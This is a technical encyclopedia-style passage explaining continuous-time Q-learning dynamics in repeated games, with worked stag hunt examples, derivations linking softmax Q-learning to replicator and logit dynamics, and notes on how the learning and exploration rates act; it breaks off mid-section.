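# Continuous-Time Q-Learning Dynamics in Repeated Games

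## The game, the agents and the question of convergence

Continuous-time Q-learning dynamics are differential equations that describe how several learning agents change their choices as they repeatedly play the same game with one another. Each agent keeps updating its estimate of the reward from each action, chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and still tries the others occasionally. The estimates come from Q-learning, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, the field that studies learning from rewards by trial and error. If the agents learn in small enough steps, their choice probabilities follow smooth curves, and mathematicians have good tools for finding out where such curves go. Most research on the subject is about whether the agents' choices settle and, if they do, on what.

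### Two agents and their payoffs

Two agents with two actions each are enough to show the problem. In the stag hunt, a standard example, each agent hunts either stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, so an agent that hunts stag earns 4 if the other joins in and only 1 if it does not. Hare pays 3 regardless. A payoff matrix collects these numbers, with a row for each of the agent's own actions and a column for each action of the other agent:

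| Own action | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 1 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

The second agent also has a matrix, with its own actions in the rows. In the stag hunt the two matrices happen to be identical. Some papers, such as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), instead put the first agent's actions in the rows of both matrices, which changes only how the formulas look.

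These payoff tables are an outside observer's description of the game, and the agents have no access to them. An agent picks an action, receives a numerical payoff, and picks again. It isn't given the rules or the other agent's payoffs, and it need not be told that another agent exists. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, stress this contrast with classical game theory, which assumes that players know exactly what game they are playing.

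A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, that add up to 1. An agent with the strategy (0.6, 0.4) hunts stag six times in ten on average. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action.

The expected reward of action i is its average payoff given how the other agent plays, Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j and yⱼ is the probability that the other agent plays j. If the other agent hunts stag half the time, the expected reward is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare. The agent with strategy (0.6, 0.4) then earns 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.7 a round on average. Multiplying the two agents' probabilities assumes that they draw their actions independently.

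A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. To verify an equilibrium, it is enough to check deviations to pure strategies, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the pure strategies' payoffs and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

The stag hunt has three equilibria. In one, both agents hunt stag, and in another, both hunt hare. The third is mixed. If the other agent hunts stag with probability y, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 1 + 3y and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so the two are equal at y = 2/3. When both agents hunt stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other agent does. In matching pennies, one agent wins if the coins match and the other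 wins if they differ, so in every pure outcome the losing agent would gain by switching.

| Game (first action, second action) | First agent's payoffs, by row | Second agent's payoffs, by row | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 1 / 3, 3 | 4, 1 / 3, 3 | Both stag; both hare; both play stag with probability 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 0 / 5, 1 | 3, 0 / 5, 1 | Both defect |
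| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 / −1, 1 | −1, 1 / 1, −1 | Both play heads with probability 1/2 |

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors earn 1 each, while two cooperators would earn 3 each. The definition of equilibrium also doesn't explain how agents who know nothing about the game would reach one, which is the question that models of learning address.

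### How an agent learns and chooses

A Q-value is an agent's running estimate of the reward from one of its actions. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, use the simplest version of the update. After playing action i and receiving reward r, the agent sets

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ).

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest reward. If α = 0.1 and the Q-value of stag starts at 0, an agent that hunts stag and earns 4 raises the value to 0.4. If it hunts stag again while the other agent hunts hare, it earns 1, and the value becomes 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.46. The newest reward now has weight 0.1 and the previous one 0.09, and each further update reduces the weight of past rewards by another 10%. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, therefore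 call the Q-value the agent's memory of an action, in which older rewards count for less.

The agent turns its Q-values into a mixed strategy by softmax choice, also called Boltzmann or logit choice. It plays action i with probability

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T),

where T is the exploration rate, or temperature. With Q-values of 1 and 0 and T = 1, the agent plays the better action with probability 0.731. At T = 0.2 the probability is 0.993. As T goes to 0 the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and as T grows without limit it chooses evenly among all its actions, however badly some of them pay. Only the gap between Q-values matters, measured in units of T, so values of 101 and 100 give the same strategy as 1 and 0.

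Another popular way to explore is ε-greedy choice, which takes the best-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Its drawback here is that the strategy jumps whenever a different action becomes the best-valued. Softmax probabilities change smoothly with the Q-values, so it is natural to describe them with ordinary differential equations.

The entropy of a strategy, H(x) = −Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, measures how evenly it spreads its probability. A pure strategy has entropy 0, and an even choice between two actions has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the maximum for two actions. The softmax strategy computed above for T = 1 has entropy 0.582, and the one for T = 0.2 has entropy 0.040.

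Entropy matters here because, among all mixed strategies, softmax maximises the average Q-value plus T times the entropy. For Q-values 1 and 0 at T = 1, softmax scores 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313, while always taking the better action scores 1 and choosing evenly scores 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193. Kianercy and Galstyan point out that this is the same trade-off, with the sign reversed, as minimising free energy at temperature T in physics.

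### Why several learners have a harder problem than one

Suppose the second agent in the stag hunt stops learning and hunts stag half the time from then on. The first agent then only has to learn the fixed average payoffs of its two actions, 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare. With a small constant learning rate, its Q-values eventually stay close to these payoffs, and at T = 0.2 it hunts stag with a probability of about 0.076. For a lone learner in a fixed environment, Q-learning has been proved to find the best policy under two conditions given by Bloembergen and colleagues. The agent must try every action often enough, and its learning rate must shrink towards zero.

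When the second agent also learns, the first agent's better choice can change even though the game stays the same. If the second agent hunts stag with probability 0.8, stag is worth 3.4 to the first agent and is the better choice. If that probability drifts down to 0.6, stag is worth 2.8 and hare is better. The first agent's Q-values still reflect rewards from the earlier period, so it goes on favouring stag for a while. As newer rewards move it towards hare, the second agent earns less from hunting stag. Each agent's learning therefore helps to change which action is best for it. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, took this loss of the single-agent guarantees as their reason for studying the learning process directly.

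The other agent's changing behaviour disrupts learning more in some games than in others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this by fixing the other agent at each of its pure actions in turn. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting yield 3 and 5 against one action, and 0 and 1 against the other, so defecting is better both times. In the stag hunt, the agent's two actions yield 4 and 3 in one case, and 1 and 3 in the other, so the better action changes. Learning is therefore close to a single-agent problem in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt.

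These agents have no state, meaning they do not condition their choices on past moves. Theorists of repeated games usually allow strategies that do, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Under such strategies, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be worthwhile. An agent with one Q-value per action cannot represent tit-for-tat, because it has a single value for "cooperate" and no separate value for "cooperate after the other player cooperated". It also cannot learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent, at least not in the obvious way. If it defects and receives a payoff of 5, that payoff updates the Q-value for defecting, but the punishment arrives a round later and updates the Q-value for whatever action the agent plays then. In this basic model, repetition only gives the agents many rounds in which to learn. Giving them a memory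 of recent moves leads to a larger model with different results.

### What "converge" can mean

In the strictest sense, convergence means that each agent's mixed strategy approaches a fixed limit. The agents' actions may still vary, since an agent whose strategy has settled at (0.6, 0.4) keeps switching between stag and hare. For softmax learners with positive T, the limit is generally a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent plays the softmax response to the others, rather than a Nash equilibrium. If there are several such equilibria, the starting position can determine which one the agents reach, so proving convergence may not be enough to predict the outcome.

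A weaker requirement is that average play settles, even if play itself does not. In matching pennies, for example, when both agents play heads, the second wants to switch to tails. The first then wants to switch to tails too, after which the second wants to return to heads, and the first follows again. Agents that repeat this cycle and spend equal time at each of the four pairs of actions never settle. Yet each plays heads half the time, so their average play is the Nash equilibrium.

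Averaging each agent's strategy separately loses any coordination between them. If two agents in the stag hunt alternate in step between both hunting stag and both hunting hare, each hunts stag half the time and they average 3.5 a round. Two agents who chose independently and evenly would choose different actions in half the rounds and average 2.75. Some results therefore concern the average of the joint play, meaning how often each pair of actions occurs.

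One can also drop the demand that anything settles and ask only that regret stays small. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the other agents' actual play and what the agent did earn. For continuous time, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, write the regret of an agent up to time τ as

R(τ) = max over x′ of ∫₀^τ [u(x′, y(t)) − u(x(t), y(t))] dt,

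where u is the agent's expected reward, x(t) its strategy, y(t) the strategies of the others and x′ any strategy held fixed throughout. Say that over ten rounds of matching pennies the opponent showed heads seven times. Always playing heads would have earned the matching agent 7 − 3 = 4. If the agent in fact won six rounds and lost four, it earned 2, and its regret is 2, or 0.2 a round. "Small" usually means that regret per round goes to zero. A stronger property is that the total never exceeds some constant.

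If play settles at a point, average play settles too, but regret can still be large. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with a very high exploration rate quickly settle at choosing each action about half the time. Each earns about 2.25 a round, while always defecting against the same opponent would earn 3, so their regret grows by about 0.75 a round for as long as they play. Agents can also have no regret without settling. In matching pennies, play loops forever, but the agents have no regret at the end of each full loop because no fixed strategy would have earned more than their own average of zero. A theorem about one kind of convergence can therefore leave the others undecided.

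One also cannot tell which kind is present from the rewards. Garrido-Merchán simulates learning without exploration in rock-paper-scissors and finds that the strategy circles the equilibrium indefinitely while the average reward stays at exactly zero. Someone who plotted only the reward might well conclude that learning had finished.

### Where the equations came from

The link between reinforcement learning and evolution dates from the 1990s. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) applied a psychological theory of learning, published by Bush and Mosteller in the 1950s, to games and let the learning steps shrink. Under certain conditions, the result is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its payoff minus the agent's average payoff. Their learners had no Q-values and no softmax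 rule. The softmax rule came from economics. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed an equilibrium for players who make errors, with errors that lose more payoff being less likely, and fitted it to data from laboratory experiments. Sato and Crutchfield combined the two approaches in 2002. They gave each agent fading memories of its rewards and a softmax rule, derived coupled equations for the agents' strategies, and found that play in rock-paper-scissors could become cyclic or chaotic. A year later, Tuyls and colleagues derived the corresponding equations for Q-learning and interpreted exploitation as selection and exploration as mutation. Both derivations add one term to the replicator equation, which comes from the agents' forgetting and exploration and pushes their strategies towards choosing every action with equal probability.

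## From the Q-value update to the differential equation

A softmax Q-learner's strategy changes in small random jumps, one per round. The size of each jump depends on which action the other agent drew, and only the action just played gets a new Q-value. Turning these jumps into a smooth curve requires averaging over many rounds, and most of the theory's assumptions enter at that step.

### Averaging the rewards

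Kianercy and Galstyan divide time into short intervals of length δt and replace α with αδt. During an interval the agent keeps its strategy fixed, plays many rounds and works out the average reward rᵢ of each action. At the end it updates all its Q-values together:

Qᵢ(t + δt) = Qᵢ(t) + α δt [rᵢ(t) − Qᵢ(t)].

Subtracting Qᵢ(t), dividing by δt and letting δt go to zero gives

dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ).

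Each Q-value moves towards the current expected reward of its action, at a speed proportional to the distance left.

This calculation assumes that strategies change so slowly that they are practically constant while the rewards average out. Sato and Crutchfield describe this as two time scales, with learning much slower than interaction. The calculation also assumes that the agents draw their actions independently, so that the average reward is rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ, and that α and T stay constant.

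The equation also assumes that every Q-value moves at the same rate α, however rarely the agent plays the action. In the plain algorithm, an action that the agent plays one round in ten gets a tenth of the updates, so the agent follows a different equation unless the algorithm corrects for this. Kianercy and Galstyan mention one correction, dividing each update by the frequency of the action. Action i then gets an update of size (α/xᵢ)(r − Qᵢ) with probability xᵢ, so the expected change is again α(rᵢ − Qᵢ). Alternatively, the agent could find out what its unplayed actions would have earned. Leonardos and colleagues point out that this version coincides, up to a constant factor in the rewards, with a special case of experience-weighted attraction, a model of human learning.

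Finally, the steps must be small enough for the randomness to cancel. Gao and Pavel (2018) note in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* that a step-by-step version of the equation follows the smooth curve as closely as one likes over any finite time if the step is small enough. Over an unlimited time, small errors at each step could still add up.

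### Eliminating the Q-values

The softmax rule links the Q-values to the strategy. Taking logarithms of it gives

ln xᵢ = Qᵢ/T − ln Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T).

The last term is the same for every action, and its time derivative is (1/T) Σⱼ xⱼ dQⱼ/dt. Differentiating both sides therefore yields

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (1/T) [dQᵢ/dt − Σⱼ xⱼ dQⱼ/dt].

The left side is the growth rate of the probability of action i. It is positive when the Q-value of i rises faster than the average Q-value, weighted by the agent's own strategy. Write r̄ = Σⱼ xⱼrⱼ for the average reward and Q̄ = Σⱼ xⱼQⱼ for the average Q-value. Substituting dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ) gives

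(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (α/T) [rᵢ − r̄ − (Qᵢ − Q̄)].

The Q-values are still there, but only as differences from their average, and the strategy determines those differences. By the logarithmic form of the softmax rule, Qᵢ = T ln xᵢ + c, where c is the same for all actions and cancels in Qᵢ − Q̄. What remains is

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (α/T) [rᵢ − r̄ − T(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)].

These are the Q-learning dynamics. Each agent has one equation per action, and the agents' equations are coupled because rᵢ depends on what the others play. In a two-agent game with payoff matrices A and B, the reward vectors are Ay for the first agent and Bx for the second. The equations no longer contain Q-values, so the current strategies alone determine how play continues.

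The logarithms come from the softmax rule. In *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013) carry out the same derivation for a family of smooth choice rules, each of which maximises the average score minus a penalty on lopsided strategies. The penalty Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, which is minus the entropy, leads to softmax and to the factor xᵢ in the replicator equation. With the penalty −Σᵢ ln xᵢ, the factor becomes xᵢ² and the equation is no longer of replicator type.

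### What the two terms do

The part (α/T)(rᵢ − r̄) is the replicator equation, up to a constant factor, and favours actions that earn more than average. The rest, −α(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ), contains no payoffs. It lowers the probability of actions that the agent plays often and raises the probability of rare ones. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* shows that this part, acting alone, increases entropy. The entropy H(x) then grows at a rate of α times the variance of ln xᵢ under the agent's strategy. This variance is positive unless all the actions in use are equally likely, when it is zero.

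The pull towards even choice is strongest for very rare actions. As xᵢ goes to zero, −ln xᵢ grows without limit while payoff differences stay bounded, so no action's probability can fall to zero. In the stag hunt at T = 0.5, this term adds about 6.9 to the square bracket for an action with a probability of one in a million, and the payoff comparison can subtract at most 2.

As a technical exception, an action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because dxᵢ/dt equals the growth rate times xᵢ, and xᵢ ln xᵢ goes to zero as xᵢ does. Pure strategies are therefore rest points of the equation, as Leonardos and colleagues observe, but a softmax learner with finite Q-values never starts at a pure strategy.

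That exception bears on a disagreement about how to interpret the second term. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) treats it as mutation, as Tuyls and colleagues did earlier. *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (2009), which derives the same equation for agents with a continuum of actions, holds that the term has no direct analogue in population biology. The second view seems more accurate. In standard models of mutation, a type that has died out reappears because other types keep producing a few individuals of it, whereas here it would not. Mutation is still a fair description of the term's effect in the interior.

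The two parts conflict in the following example. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt hunts stag with probability 0.9, the other agent does so with probability 0.8, T = 0.5, and α = 0.1. Stag is then worth 3.4 and hare is worth 3, so the agent's average reward is 3.36.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Probability xᵢ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| rᵢ − r̄ | 0.040 | −0.360 |
| ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ | 0.220 | −1.978 |
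| Square bracket | −0.070 | 0.629 |
| Growth rate (bracket × α/T) | −0.0140 | 0.1258 |
| dxᵢ/dt | −0.0126 | 0.0126 |

Stag is the better action, but its probability falls by about 0.0126 a round because the agent already plays it more often than a payoff difference of 0.4 can sustain at this exploration rate. At T = 0.1, the bracket for stag would be 0.040 − 0.022 = 0.018, and the probability would rise.

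One can compare this with an actual update of both Q-values. Leonardos and colleagues show that a single step changes the strategy to

xᵢ(new) ∝ xᵢ^(1−α) exp(αrᵢ/T),

where ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. The power 1 − α flattens the old strategy and the exponential tilts it towards better-paid actions. In the example, the step lowers the probability of stag from 0.9 to 0.8867, a drop of 0.0133. That is 6% more than the differential equation predicts. With α = 0.01 the discrepancy is about 0.6%.

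An interior point is a rest point when the square bracket is zero for every action. Then rᵢ − T ln xᵢ is the same for every action, so xᵢ is proportional to exp(rᵢ/T). Each agent is therefore playing the softmax response to the others, and the interior rest points are exactly the quantal response equilibria. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists.

### The entropy-adjusted game

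One can also absorb the second term into the payoffs. Suppose that each agent's payoff is not just its expected reward but

uᴴ(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢrᵢ + T H(x),

its reward plus T times the entropy of its own strategy. The marginal payoff of action i, meaning the derivative of uᴴ with respect to xᵢ, is rᵢ − T(ln xᵢ + 1). If one puts these marginal payoffs into the replicator equation, the constant −T cancels against its own average and the square bracket of the Q-learning dynamics appears. Leonardos and Piliouras prove this as a lemma. Q-learning with exploration is therefore learning without exploration in a different game, run at speed α/T.

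In the example, the marginal payoffs are 2.95 for stag and 3.65 for hare. Hare is the better action by this standard because playing it slightly more often adds so much entropy.

Unlike in an ordinary game, an agent's payoff in the adjusted game is not linear in its own strategy, so no payoff matrix can represent it, and the value of an action depends on how often the agent already plays it. Because entropy is strictly concave, each agent has exactly one best response to the others, the softmax strategy. Gao and Pavel prove that the rest points of the learning process are Nash equilibria of the adjusted game. A theorem about the replicator equation may therefore carry over to Q-learning, as long as its proof doesn't rely on payoffs being linear in each agent's own strategy.

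*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) uses the same correspondence to connect Q-learning with follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms from online optimisation. These algorithms pick the strategy that would have done best so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme strategies. The replicator equation is the continuous-time version with an entropy penalty, and the Q-learning dynamics are the replicator equation in the adjusted game.

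### Log-ratio coordinates

The equation becomes simpler if one measures each action against a reference action. Let uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₁). Subtracting the growth rate of x₁ from that of xᵢ removes both averages and leaves

duᵢ/dt = (α/T)(rᵢ − r₁) − αuᵢ.

The exploration term is now a linear decay. Without payoff differences, every uᵢ would decay exponentially to zero, where all actions are equally likely. When payoffs differ, uᵢ moves towards (rᵢ − r₁)/T. This simple form follows from the softmax rule, which makes uᵢ equal to (Qᵢ − Q₁)/T.

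With hare as the reference action in the stag hunt, the log-ratio for stag is u = ln(x/(1 − x)). The payoff difference is 3y − 2, which lies between −2 and 1 whatever the other agent does. At T = 0.5, u always moves towards a value between −4 and 2, so in the long run the agent's probability of hunting stag must lie between 0.018 and 0.881, apart from an error that decays exponentially. The example's starting value of 0.9 is outside this range, so the probability could not have stayed there against any opponent. Coucheney and colleagues use the same kind of bound to prove that interior trajectories stay away from the boundary in every finite game.

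Sato and Crutchfield also use these coordinates to show how a small cloud of starting points evolves for two agents with N actions each. The cloud's volume, measured in log-ratios, shrinks at the constant rate (N − 1)(α_X + α_Y), where α_X and α_Y are the agents' learning rates. The rate doesn't depend on the payoffs, because an agent's expected rewards depend only on the other agent's strategy. If neither agent forgets, the volume stays constant. Shrinking volume does not by itself mean that play settles at a point, since the cloud can also flatten onto a loop or a more complicated shape.

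### Free energy for a single learner

If the other agents stop learning, the rewards rᵢ are constant and the equation describes a descent. What falls is Kianercy and Galstyan's free energy,

F(x) = −Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + T Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ,

which is minus the adjusted payoff uᴴ. Differentiating F along the Q-learning dynamics gives

dF/dt = −(α/T) Var(rᵢ − T ln xᵢ),

where Var is the variance across actions, weighted by the agent's strategy. F falls until rᵢ − T ln xᵢ is the same for all actions, which is the softmax response. In the example, F starts at −3.523 and falls to its minimum of −3.586, where the agent hunts stag with probability 0.690.

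When the other agents learn too, the free energy surface changes while the agent descends it. If the other agent's probability of hunting stag drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the first agent's free energy rises from −3.523 to −2.983 with no change in its own strategy. The free energy argument therefore proves convergence for one learner, but not for several, at least without some further property of the game.

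### One equation in several notations

Papers use different notation for the same dynamics, and T and α do not always stand for the same quantities.

Sato and Crutchfield add the whole reward to the Q-value and let the old value decay, so that dQᵢ/dt = rᵢ − αQᵢ. Their softmax rule uses exp(βQᵢ), where β is the sensitivity of choice to past rewards. The result is

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = β(rᵢ − r̄) − α(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ).

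This is the equation derived above with T = α/β. Under this convention, Q-values settle near rᵢ/α rather than rᵢ, so β alone does not determine how much an agent explores. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) uses the same convention and reaches continuous time by letting α and β go to zero with their ratio fixed. The Q-values grow as fast as β shrinks, so choice does not become purely random in this limit.

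| Work | Scores | Choice rule | Learning rate | Exploration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kianercy and Galstyan; Leonardos and colleagues | dQ/dt = α(r − Q) | softmax(Q/T) | α | T |
| Sato and Crutchfield | dQ/dt = r − αQ | softmax(βQ) | α | α/β |
| *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* | Q ← (1 − α)Q + r | softmax(βQ) | α | α/β |
| Coucheney and colleagues | dy/dt = r − Ty | softmax(ηy) | T | T/η |
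| Gao and Pavel | dz/dt = γ(r − z) | softmax(z/ε) | γ | ε |

In Coucheney and colleagues' work, T is a rate of forgetting. It equals the exploration rate only when η = 1, the case they treat most fully. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) uses the name "exponential replicator dynamics" and two parameters, a and k, whose ratio a/k is the exploration rate.

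Kianercy and Galstyan, like Leonardos and colleagues, also change the unit of time. If one new unit lasts T/α rounds (five in the example), the factor α/T disappears from the equation. With two agents, this removes both factors only if α/T is the same for both. If the agents share a learning rate but explore at different rates, their factors still differ, which affects the path of play but not its rest points.

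Two slips in the literature could mislead someone who checks the algebra. Leonardos and Piliouras state Sato and Crutchfield's final equation but start from dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ) and exp(βQᵢ), which would give αβ instead of β in front of the payoff term. They also omit the weights xⱼ from an intermediate formula for the average of dQⱼ/dt, as do Leonardos and colleagues, whose appendix gives the full derivation with the weights.

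### The logit dynamic and smooth fictitious play

Another equation has the same interior rest points and is easy to confuse with this one. In the logit dynamic, a strategy moves straight towards the softmax response to current play:

dx/dt = softmax(r/T) − x.

Multiplying the right side of the logit dynamic by α gives the change per round. In the example, the softmax response is 0.690, so the probability of stag would fall by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.690) = 0.021 a round, compared with 0.0126 under the Q-learning dynamics. The logit dynamic also immediately brings back an action whose probability is exactly zero, which the Q-learning dynamics do not. If rewards are fixed, both move to the same point, but the logit dynamic follows a straight line in the probabilities and Q-learning follows one in the log-ratios.

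The logit dynamic belongs to a different model of learning, called fictitious play. In this model, an agent knows its own payoffs, forms a belief about its opponents' strategies from their past actions, and plays a best response to that belief. The smooth or stochastic version, which *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (2022) describes, adds a perturbation such as entropy to the agent's payoff, so that the response becomes softmax. The belief moves towards the latest observation by a step that can shrink over time, which produces an ordinary average, or stay constant, which gives recent play more weight.

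A Q-learner has no beliefs about anyone. Still, in two-player games the two models are almost the same. Let both agents have learning rate α, and define the recency-weighted averages of their play, X and Y, by

dX/dt = α(x − X) and dY/dt = α(y − Y).

Now compare the first agent's Q-values with AY, the payoffs that its actions would earn against the second agent's average play. The Q-values satisfy dQ/dt = α(Ay − Q), and multiplying the equation for Y by A gives d(AY)/dt = α(Ay − AY). Subtracting one from the other yields

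d(Q − AY)/dt = −α(Q − AY).

The current strategy y has dropped out, and the difference decays exponentially at rate α however the agents play. After a time of 5/α, less than 1% of it is left. From then on the first agent plays, to a close approximation, x = softmax(AY/T), and so

dX/dt = α[softmax(AY/T) − X].

This is the logit dynamic, with X and Y in place of current play. Actual play x follows the Q-learning dynamics, while its recency-weighted average comes to follow the logit dynamic. The agent behaves as if it had a belief about its opponent, because its Q-values record how the opponent's past play affected payoffs.

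If the averages converge, so do the Q-values, and play converges to the same quantal response equilibrium. The converse also holds. If play keeps cycling, the averages cycle too, but with smaller swings and a lag. Researchers can therefore use economists' results on smooth fictitious play to study Q-learners. Leslie and Collins took this indirect route to their two-player convergence results in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, according to Gao and Pavel. In *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (2002), Leslie and Collins had already built a learner that needs no model of its opponents and shown that it behaves like smooth fictitious play in the long run. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, found that the expected motion of stochastic fictitious play and that of reinforcement learning with experimentation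 are both perturbed forms of the replicator equation.

The argument extends to polymatrix games, which are networks of agents where each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game and each agent adds up its payoffs. An agent's rewards are a sum of terms, each linear in one neighbour's strategy, so the average payoff still equals the payoff against average play. The common learning rate matters more in a network, because neighbours with different learning rates would need different averages of the same agent's play. With only two agents, one could average each agent's play at the other's learning rate and obtain a logit dynamic with two speeds.

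When three or more agents interact jointly, an agent's expected reward is no longer linear in its opponents' strategies. Suppose that an action gives the first agent a reward of 1 if the second and third agents both choose their own first action, and 0 otherwise. If they do so independently with probabilities y and z, the expected reward is yz. Now let y and z both be 0.9 half the time and both be 0.1 the other half, switching quickly compared with 1/α. The Q-value settles near the average reward, which is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. An agent that kept separate beliefs about its two opponents would expect only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because each opponent chooses its first action half the time on average.

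With Y and Z for the recency-weighted averages of y and z, the difference D = Q − YZ now satisfies

dD/dt = −αD + α(y − Y)(z − Z).

The extra term is positive when the two opponents deviate from their averages in the same direction, and it keeps D from decaying to zero as long as they keep moving together. One could replace the separate averages with an average of joint play, and the Q-values would match the payoffs against that average. The averages would then no longer form a logit dynamic, because the joint average cannot be recovered from the separate ones. The extra term is zero once play has settled, so the rest points agree in these games too, but the convergence proofs do not transfer in this way. Gao and Pavel instead analyse the Q-values directly, which works for any number of agents.

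## What the learning rate and the exploration rate each control

The log-ratio form of the equation separates the two parameters. With uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/x₁), it reads

duᵢ/dt = α[(rᵢ − r₁)/T − uᵢ].

In the equation for the log-ratio, the exploration rate T appears only in the target, (rᵢ − r₁)/T, and the learning rate α appears only as the coefficient that sets how fast the log-ratio moves towards that target. In the equation for the probabilities, the payoff term has the factor α/T, so T seems to affect the speed as well.

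### The learning rate as memory

For an agent whose Q-values start at zero, Leonardos and colleagues solve dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ) and obtain

Qᵢ(t) = α ∫₀ᵗ e^(−αs) rᵢ(t − s) ds.

A reward from s rounds ago has weight αe^(−αs), so the Q-value is an average of past rewards with exponentially decaying weights. Once the agent has played for a long time, the weighted average age of these rewards is 1/α rounds. With α = 0.1, the last 10 rounds have 63% of the weight and the last 30 have 95%.

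*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) uses "discount factor" for 1 − α, the weight of the old Q-value, which discounts the past. In the full Q-learning algorithm, for environments with states, the term usually means the weight of future rewards, a parameter the agents here don't have.

A long memory makes an agent slow to respond to change. Suppose the other agent in the stag hunt has hunted stag with probability 0.8 for a long time and then drops to 0.6 for good, which makes hare the better choice. The Q-value of stag is 2.8 + 0.6e^(−αt) at time t after the change, and it falls below 3, the payoff of hare, at t = (ln 3)/α. This takes 11 rounds for α = 0.1 and 110 rounds for α = 0.01.

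A high learning rate α gives the agent a short memory, which makes its Q-values noisy. If the other agent hunts stag half the time, stag yields 4 or 1 at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the agent updates the Q-value of stag every round, its estimate fluctuates around 2.5 with standard deviation 1.5√(α/(2 − α)). This is 0.34 for α = 0.1 and 0.11 for α = 0.01, while the expected payoffs of stag and hare differ by only 0.5. The differential equation leaves out this noise, which is one reason it describes slow learners better.

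If all agents share one learning rate α, measuring time in units of 1/α rounds removes α from every equation. Agents with α = 0.1 and agents with α = 0.01 then follow the same curve from the same starting point, but the slower learners need ten times as many rounds. In the differential equation, a common learning rate therefore does not affect where play goes or whether it settles.

In the step-by-step algorithm, the learning rate α can affect whether agents converge, even without noise. Suppose both agents in matching pennies update all their Q-values each round with the expected rewards. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies their distance from it by √((1 − α)² + α²/T²), so they approach it only if α < 2T²/(1 + T²). At T = 0.2 the limit is 0.077, so agents with α = 0.1 overshoot and move away from the equilibrium, although the differential equation predicts that they will reach it.

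### Agents that learn at different speeds

Giving each agent k its own learning rate αₖ does not move the rest points, because a zero derivative stays zero when multiplied by αₖ. But the agents follow a different path, so in a game with several rest points they may end up at a different one.

Papers that remove the factor αₖ/Tₖ by rescaling time assume that this factor is the same for all agents. Kianercy and Galstyan, Leonardos and colleagues, and Hussain and colleagues all give each agent its own exploration rate and still leave the factor out. Taken literally, their equations describe agents whose learning rates are proportional to their exploration rates, so an agent with twice another's exploration rate also has twice its learning rate. Sato and Crutchfield keep a separate speed for each agent.

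For some results the omission is harmless. With two agents and two actions each, let p be the effect of a small change in the second agent's log-ratio on the first agent's target, and q the effect in the other direction. Near a rest point, the log-ratios change according to the matrix

| | First agent's log-ratio | Second agent's log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the first | −α₁ | α₁p |
| Change in the second | α₂q | −α₂ |

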